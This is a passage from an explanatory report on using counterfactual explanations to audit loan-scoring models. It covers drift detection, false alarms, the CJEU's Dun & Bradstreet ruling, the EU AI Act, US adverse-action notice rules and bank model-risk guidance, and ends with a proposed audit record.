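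Artelt and colleagues also propose a way to find the inputs whose explanations changed most. On artificial data, the top 10 of 200 inputs showed the same pattern as the full set, with less noise. These inputs help to describe a change, but they will tend to exaggerate its average size, so the auditor should measure that on a random sample.

*Contrasting Explanations for Understanding and Regularizing Model Adaptations* (2022), the journal version of this work, leaves open whether some changes in a model's reasoning are undetectable with counterfactuals. In the loan model, for example, if the auditor stores points only for applicants in unflagged postcodes and lets only income vary, the auditor will never detect a higher penalty for flagged postcodes.

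### Following groups through a change

In September 2025, Stępka and Stefanowski extended the comparison to group counterfactuals, in which a cluster of similar people shares one change vector. They combine three layers of evidence:

- **Data.** The average of each feature within each class, before and after the drift.
- **Model.** The average absolute difference between the old and new models' predictions, both overall and around each cluster.
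- **Explanations.** The position of each cluster and the size and direction of its change vector.

To compare the explanations, they match each old cluster with a new one by the straight-line distance between their centres. They then calculate the cosine between the two change vectors and check which features account for the difference. They tested the approach on three artificial datasets with two features each, where they knew what had changed.

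| What changed | Data | Model disagreement | Group counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subgroup of class 1 vanished | Class 1's average on the second feature fell from 0.5 to 0.1 | About 0 | One cluster disappeared, and the other vectors changed moderately |
| Two subgroups swapped labels | Both classes' averages changed substantially | About 0.5 overall, and 1.0 in the two subgroups | Two clusters swapped classes, and the vectors reversed |
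| Some subgroups moved and the boundary shifted | Class 1's average on the first feature fell from 0.5 to 0.2 | 0.1 overall, and 0.318 around one cluster | That cluster moved and its vector turned, while another cluster disappeared |

In the first case, the two models made almost identical predictions, so a monitor that compared only predictions would have reported no change. The clusters showed which subgroup had vanished. Stępka and Stefanowski also conclude from the altered vectors that the model's underlying logic had shifted.

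That conclusion is less certain because the vectors came from FACE, which searches through real cases. Removing a subgroup leaves FACE fewer cases to search, so the vectors could change even if the model stayed the same. An auditor could check this by running the search on the old model with the new data, since any shift would then come from the data.

In the second case, the labels had been swapped and the data had not moved. Stępka and Stefanowski argue that only the explanations showed this, but a monitor that compared all the inputs without their labels would also have found no change in the data. Together with the high disagreement between the models, that result would have pointed to swapped labels, so the group counterfactuals mainly made the swap easier to see.

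The third case makes better use of all three layers. The class averages gave only a general warning, and the disagreement score located the cluster where predictions had changed. The explanations then showed that this cluster had moved and that its points now needed a different kind of change to get the other decision.

Real loan data would be harder to analyse. The artificial data formed separate, compact clusters, and Stępka and Stefanowski expect their method to work less well when people are spread more evenly. Matching clusters by distance could also fail if two clusters move past each other, or if the software divides similar data into a different number of clusters after an update. An auditor might then report that a subgroup had disappeared when it had only merged with another.

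### False alarms

A counterfactual search can make an unchanged model appear to have changed, which is why Stępka and Stefanowski switched to the more stable FACE method. In 2023, Hinder and colleagues also listed the lack of a unique answer as a drawback of counterfactuals.

This effect can be large in the loan model. When the distance measure divides income by 6, a counterfactual with an income of 43 is as close to the original input as one with an income of 37 and an unflagged postcode. If one run returns the first and the next run returns the second, the cosine between the two changes is only 0.45, although the model is the same.

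The auditor can measure this effect by running the search twice on the same version with different seeds. If 95% of applicants have a cosine above 0.8 in that comparison, for example, only values below 0.8 should count as possible signs that an update had an effect. All three of Stępka and Stefanowski's cases contained drift, so they don't show what cosine values to expect when nothing has changed.

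Resubmitting stored points avoids the problem because it requires no new search. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, a different decision for a stored point proves that the model has changed. The change may be trivial, though, since routine retraining can shift the boundary slightly.

Moving the stored points further from the boundary reduces these alarms but makes the test less sensitive. Suppose retraining shifts an applicant's threshold by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1. If the stored points are 2 above and 2 below the threshold, routine retraining triggers an alarm about 5% of the time. But if the penalty also rises by 2, the chance of an alarm for a flagged applicant is only about 50%.

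The pattern across applicants is better evidence. A higher postcode penalty raises the income every flagged applicant needs and leaves everyone else's unchanged, which random retraining is unlikely to do. Retraining can still shift the boundary for many similar people at once, so the auditor can't treat each applicant as independent evidence. A safer test is to ask the provider for several copies of the old version, retrained on the old data with different seeds, and check whether the gap between flagged and unflagged applicants varies as much among those copies as it does between the old and new versions.

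Even a clear pattern doesn't explain why the provider's model changed. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) notes that most methods for explaining drift are exploratory and that people often need causal explanations to decide what to do. The 2023 survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* describes much of the work on explaining drift as very basic and calls for user studies. In the loan example, the penalty might have risen because the lender used new data or changed its training code. The provider could find out by training one model with the old code on the new data and another with the new code on the old data, then submitting the auditor's stored points to both.

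## What courts and regulators accept as an explanation or an audit

Most of the tests described so far depend on the provider for things such as query access, an old version of the model or retrained copies. The law determines how much of this a lender has to supply. Some rules entitle the affected person to an explanation, while others call for someone to check the model. A counterfactual could help with both, but one good enough for a letter to an applicant may be of little use to an auditor.

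| Rules | Explanation to the person? | Check of the model? | Would a counterfactual be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | Yes, for fully automated decisions with serious effects | Not as part of this right, though an authority can demand information | Possibly, if the person also learns which data the model used |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for decisions based on certain high-risk systems | Yes, once the postponed duties apply | Probably only as part of the explanation |
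| US rules on notices of credit refusal | Yes, the principal reasons | No | Only if it names every principal reason |
| US bank guidance on models | No | Yes, but the guidance isn't binding | No, but it could be one test among several |

### A European ruling on a credit score

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) came close to endorsing counterfactual explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), a dispute over a phone contract.

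A mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the case as CK after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company, found her not creditworthy enough. Austria's data-protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. The company replied that its method was a trade secret. It told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

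In 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that this explanation was inadequate. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had met its obligation, although the company had supplied nothing more. CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which saw clear signs that the company's information was false. The score the company had shown her indicated very good credit, but the profiling behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

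The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information CK would need. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. If that list also showed people's data, CK could search it for someone who differed from her in one factor and had passed. That real case would give her a counterfactual that the company had not chosen.

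The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires. The CJEU answered that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Four paragraphs of the judgment are especially relevant to counterfactuals:

- **Paragraph 59.** A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
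- **Paragraph 61.** The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. A complicated system does not excuse the company from explaining it.
- **Paragraph 62.** For profiling like CK's, the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result.
- **Paragraph 65.** If the actual result differed from the one the company reported, the company must explain the difference.

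Paragraph 59 is consistent with the FCA's experiment, in which people who saw the decision rule became worse at catching flawed logic. But an auditor would often prefer the formula.

### How far paragraph 62 goes

Paragraph 62 almost defines a counterfactual explanation, but it doesn't oblige companies to provide one. The CJEU offered it as an example of what a national court might accept, and left the decision to the Vienna court. The paragraph also doesn't ask for the smallest change that would alter the result, so several true statements about our loan applicant might pass:

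- The model would have approved you at an income of 43.
- The model would have approved you at an income of 60.
- The model would still have refused you if your income had been 5 higher.

Only the first locates the decision boundary. An auditor who compared the second with the rule's threshold of 37 would greatly overestimate the fault. The third reveals nothing, because it is also true of an income of 39 under a threshold of 43, 40 or 39.5.

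Even the first statement may not satisfy paragraph 61, because it mentions income but not postcode, and the applicant is entitled to understand which of their data the lender used. The lender could fix this by listing all the data that went into the score, or by giving a second counterfactual in which an income of 37 and an unflagged postcode would have been enough. Under the GDPR, a counterfactual is safest when it comes with a list of the data used.

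The words "actually applied" mean that a false counterfactual would not satisfy the right. But the CJEU did not require the expert's list of other people's scores, so the affected person may have no way to tell that a counterfactual is false. CK noticed a problem because a very good score contradicted the refusal. If a lender told our applicant that they needed an income of 46 when they actually needed 43, nothing the applicant knew would contradict it.

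The right also concerns explanation, and an accurate explanation can describe a bad rule. A lender that truthfully tells the applicant about the postcode penalty has explained its decision, whether or not the penalty is lawful. The explanation is meant to help the person take the next step. Article 22 of the GDPR lets people give their point of view on certain automated decisions, contest them and ask for a human to intervene.

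### Trade secrets and the role of the authority

The CJEU ruled that a company claiming its method is a trade secret must give the allegedly protected information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that the GDPR precludes such a blanket exclusion because the interests must be weighed case by case.

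This arrangement resembles the trusted third party that Yadav and colleagues suggest for auditing a dishonest provider. The authority can see what the competitor and the applicant cannot, and its staff have a duty of professional secrecy. The GDPR also lets the authority obtain all the information it needs for its tasks.

For a counterfactual audit, it matters most whether "information" includes new answers from the model. A document describing the scoring formula would reveal the postcode penalty only if the document were accurate and complete. Submitting the application at an income of 37 would test the model itself. An authority could plausibly argue that it needs such answers to check whether an explanation is true, but the CJEU did not consider this argument. The judgment is about one person's right of access, so it also doesn't establish routine checks of the model for applicants who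 never complain.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, which covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If a decision affects someone legally or in a similarly significant way, and they consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the decision's main elements and the system's role in it.

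The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. The GDPR right in CK's case covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so this one is likely to matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision after looking at a score. A counterfactual for the score would explain only part of that decision. If the model refuses our applicant and a loan officer reviews the case, the figure of 43 shows where the model's decision would have changed, but not whether the officer would have followed it. The lender would also have to explain how much weight the officer gave to the score.

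The Act also requires risk management, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems, which could give an auditor much of the material a counterfactual audit needs. But an amendment has delayed these duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Because the right in Article 86 depends on a system counting as high-risk, the delay may also limit how people can use it until then.

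### Why a reason for refusal is not a counterfactual

American lenders have had to explain refusals for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns down an applicant to give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The official name for such a refusal is "adverse action". The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on this part of the regulation, sets out what counts as a reason:

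- The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender must disclose the principal reasons and may not leave one out, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. More than four reasons are unlikely to help.
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is acceptable, and "too short a period of residence" is not necessary.
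- If one factor, such as a bankruptcy, led to automatic refusal, the lender must name it.

A reason names a feature, whereas a counterfactual gives a value at which the decision changes. The two can also involve different features. One accepted way to choose reasons for a scoring system's decision is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons.

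Suppose the applicants who just pass the deployed loan model have an average income of 39 and an average debt of 16, and one in ten of them has a flagged postcode.

| Factor | Our applicant's points | Average points of those who just pass | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 34 | 39 | 5 |
| Debt | −7 | −8 | None |
| Postcode | −6 | −0.6 | 5.4 |
| Total | 21 | 30.4 | 9.4 |

The notice would give postcode as the first reason and income as the second, so an auditor reading it would see that the model uses a forbidden feature. A counterfactual search that could change only income would return 43 without mentioning postcode, so here it would reveal less than the list of reasons.

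The opposite happens if the model has no postcode penalty but applies a threshold of 36 to everybody. The notice would then list income as the only reason, as it would under the intended rule, so it would look correct. But a counterfactual income of 43 would show that the threshold was wrong. An auditor should therefore collect both the notice and the counterfactual.

The choice of comparison group affects the reasons, much as the choice of distance affects a counterfactual. The commentary also allows lenders to compare the applicant with the average for all applicants. If that average income is 45, the income shortfall is 11 and income moves to first place. Postcode would still be second if one applicant in ten has a flag, and a lender could hardly argue that a shortfall of 5.4 was not a principal reason. But with more features, the choice of group could rank a factor too low to be reported.

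Lenders may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results, which could include counterfactuals. A search that returned an income of 37 and an unflagged postcode would identify the same two factors as the table. The income-only search would miss the postcode, so a lender that used it to select reasons would probably breach the rule. A lender that selects reasons using counterfactuals has to let every scored feature change, as an auditor would. The lender may add the figures to the notice but doesn't have to.

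When a lender refuses credit, the minimum notice the law requires falls short of its stated purpose. In guidance it has since withdrawn, the CFPB (2024) described these notices as a way for consumers to understand a refusal, improve their credit and correct lenders' mistakes. Wachter and colleagues had nearly the same aims for counterfactuals. An applicant whose notice gives only "income" as the reason can't tell how much more they need or whether the lender applied the wrong threshold.

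### The American rules in late 2026

The duty to give reasons still stands, but much of the official guidance on how it applies to AI has been withdrawn. On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents in a notice published in the Federal Register (2025), including a 2022 circular on refusals based on complex algorithms and a 2023 circular on the proper use of its sample notices. The guidance was not binding, so withdrawing it did not change the regulation or its commentary. A lender that uses machine learning must still give reasons that accurately describe the factors it scored.

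In the same notice, the Bureau announced that it was reducing enforcement to what statutes require, and pointed out that state authorities and other federal agencies share many of its responsibilities. A lender that omits a principal reason from its adverse action notices is still breaking the rule, but the CFPB may now be less likely to take action against it.

Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, a column in a mortgage trade publication, reports that the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026. This is unconfirmed. Under the reported circular, lenders that use complex algorithms remain responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons, even if a model is proprietary or hard to interpret. Liput may have confused it with the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, which covers closely matching subject matter and has a number that differs only in the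 year. Either way, the existing commentary already requires accurate reasons. Liput also advises lenders to document how they turn a model's output into the reasons on a notice so that reviewers can check the reasoning independently, which would also help a counterfactual auditor.

A 2026 change to Regulation B affects what an auditor can use as the intended rule. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), the new rule took effect on 21 July and removed the provisions that supported liability for disparate impact. Disparate impact arises when a seemingly neutral policy harms a protected group more than others without adequate justification. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted some special lending programmes. None of these changes concerns the notices.

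In the loan example, an auditor could previously have cited Regulation B as one basis for testing whether the postcode penalty falls harder on one racial group. The auditor can still compare the groups, but a gap between them is no longer grounds for a disparate-impact claim under the regulation, so the auditor needs another standard, such as the lender's own policy or a state law. A counterfactual that changes only the applicant's sex is less affected, because ECOA itself still prohibits lenders from discriminating by sex.

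The rule may not last, because it is being challenged in court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, announced a lawsuit on 29 October. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations are challenging all three changes in a federal court in Massachusetts. An audit file should therefore record the dates of both the model and the legal rule used in the audit.

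### Bank guidance on whether a model "performs as intended"

Notices explain single decisions. American bank supervisors also publish guidance on checking whole models, which is closer to the purpose of a counterfactual audit. The Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) on 17 April 2026, together with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance replaced SR 11-7, which had shaped banks' practice since 2011.

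Under the new guidance, development generally starts with a clear statement of the model's purpose, and testing evaluates whether the model "performs as intended". The guidance doesn't mention counterfactuals. Its examples of testing include trying the model on data from outside the training sample or from another period, comparing alternative assumptions, and checking data quality. A bank could run all these tests and still miss the postcode penalty.

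Counterfactual tests could still fit into most parts of the guidance. The right-hand column of this table is an inference, since the agencies let each bank choose its own tests.

| Part of the guidance | What a counterfactual test could add |
|---|---|
| Testing during development | Submit applications at the written rule's threshold, and restore forbidden features to their original values |
| Conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design makes sense | Search for applicants whom a higher income would hurt |
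| Outcomes analysis, which compares outputs with real events | Nothing directly, because it needs data such as repayments |
| Ongoing monitoring | Resubmit stored points on both sides of the decision boundary |
| Models from outside vendors | Query the model when the vendor won't share its code |

The guidance leaves the most room for counterfactuals under conceptual soundness. The agencies accept that examining a model's theory may be impractical for some models, and that "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models may work better. Counterfactuals are an obvious candidate, but heat maps, feature scores or local equations would fit the guidance equally well.

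The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts with enough independence and influence to get a model changed. This partly addresses the worry that the audited party controls the evidence. However, Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies now put less emphasis on independence. They consider the rigour of a review more important than the reviewers' place in the organisation, and they have dropped detailed passages on reporting lines, pay and checking computer code. They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit-scoring models.

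Internal reviewers usually have full access to the model, which outsiders rarely get. But the bank also chooses the search settings, so selective disclosure is still a problem for a supervisor who receives the results.

### Limits of the bank guidance

SR 26-2 doesn't require any bank to run these tests. The agencies write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The figure in the 2011 guidance was $1 billion, according to Orrick.

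The guidance's definition of a model excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing to cover. A language model that reads mortgage applications would therefore fall outside the guidance, even though counterfactual audits can test such systems, and counterfactual edits have shown that some models treat neighbourhoods differently.

Deterministic rule-based processes are also outside the definition if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them. This would probably exclude the small rule-based loan system that refused Alex, even though code like that can also depart from written policy. The intended rule in our loan example is simple arithmetic, so it is not a "model" in this sense. A version with similar weights estimated from repayment data could count as one if a supervisor thought the method complex enough, even though an auditor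 would run the same searches on both.

For systems outside the guidance, the agencies expect banks to rely on their general risk management. The OCC has since published *Super Intelligence* (4 November 2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. (Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence.) A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists credit decisions among the uses the framework covers.

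Several of the considerations in the framework fit a counterfactual audit well:

- A bank may document what a system is designed to do and not to do, before deployment and after any material change. If the document includes the criteria for a decision, an auditor can use it as the intended rule.
- Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. A penalty that changes one decision in a hundred could easily vanish in an average.
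- The amount of testing, and how independent it is, may depend on how much is at stake in the particular use.

Morrison Foerster stress that the framework sets no new requirements for banks. It shows what an examiner might ask about. State examiners have a similar resource. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

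Colorado's approach gives customers more. From 1 January 2027, banks there will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). They must also show customers all the data that AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes. The state's definition of financial services expressly includes loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

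A counterfactual alone would not meet the Colorado duty, because it includes only the features that change. Full disclosure of the data works well for catching wrong entries, which participants in the FCA's experiment spotted easily. Disclosure would show our applicant that the lender used their postcode, but not that the postcode raised the income they needed by 6. The applicant couldn't correct the postcode flag, because it is accurate.

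Researchers have used counterfactuals to audit real products, including two smartphone apps for identifying skin cancer. These were academic studies with their own standards, so they don't show what evidence a bank supervisor or a court would accept. An auditor using counterfactuals in a regulated setting will have to justify the method as well as the findings, which requires good records.

### A minimum file for a counterfactual audit

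SR 26-2 recommends "adequate documentation" but does not list what a counterfactual audit should record. The list below draws on the tests and legal rules discussed so far, and no regulator has prescribed it. The entries on the right are invented for the loan example.

| Record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| The intended rule, with its source and date | Credit policy of 1 March: approve if income − 0.5 × debt is at least 30; ignore postcode |
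| The model version, and evidence that the lender uses it | Version 7, with a digital fingerprint; it reproduces all of 200 real decisions |
| Who ran the search, and with what access | An outside auditor, with queries through a third party |
| How the auditor chose the cases | 100 approved and 100 refused applicants at random, plus 50 from flagged postcodes |
| Search settings, with the date the auditor fixed them | Method, software version, distance, income scale, features free to change, seeds, tie-breaking and query limit |
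| Each factual instance and counterfactual, with the model's outputs | Income 34, debt 14, flagged: refuse. Income 43, debt 14, flagged: approve |
| Direct tests of the rule | Income 37, flagged: refuse. Income 37, unflagged: approve |
| Searches that found nothing or ran out of time | No debt is low enough for this applicant; three other searches reached the query limit |
| What the lender told the applicant | A notice that gives "income" as the only reason |
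| Findings and repairs | Flagged applicants need 6 more in income than the rule requires; the lender will retrain and the auditor will retest |

The search settings need a date to show that nobody chose them after seeing the results. Anyone with access to version 7 can use the direct tests to confirm the violation, even if they distrust the search, so the lender has to keep a working copy of that version for as long as someone might dispute the result.

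The row on what the lender told the applicant lets an auditor check the notice against the rules on explanations. In this example, the notice is incomplete because it omits postcode, one of the principal reasons for the refusal. An auditor who looked only at the model would have found the postcode penalty but missed the breach in the notice.

The full file contains other people's data and enough detail to help a competitor copy the model, so the lender can't simply send it to an applicant who asks for an explanation. In the European Union, under the approach in CK's case, the lender would give the full file to the authority or court and a short statement to the applicant. For our applicant, the statement might be: "We used your income, debt and postcode. We would have approved you at an income of 43, or at 37 with a different postcode." This lists the data, as paragraph 61 requires, and shows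 how a variation in the data would have changed the result, as paragraph 62 suggests. It also gives both principal reasons that an American notice would need. If the lender intended the model to ignore postcode, sending this statement would mean admitting that the model had broken that rule.
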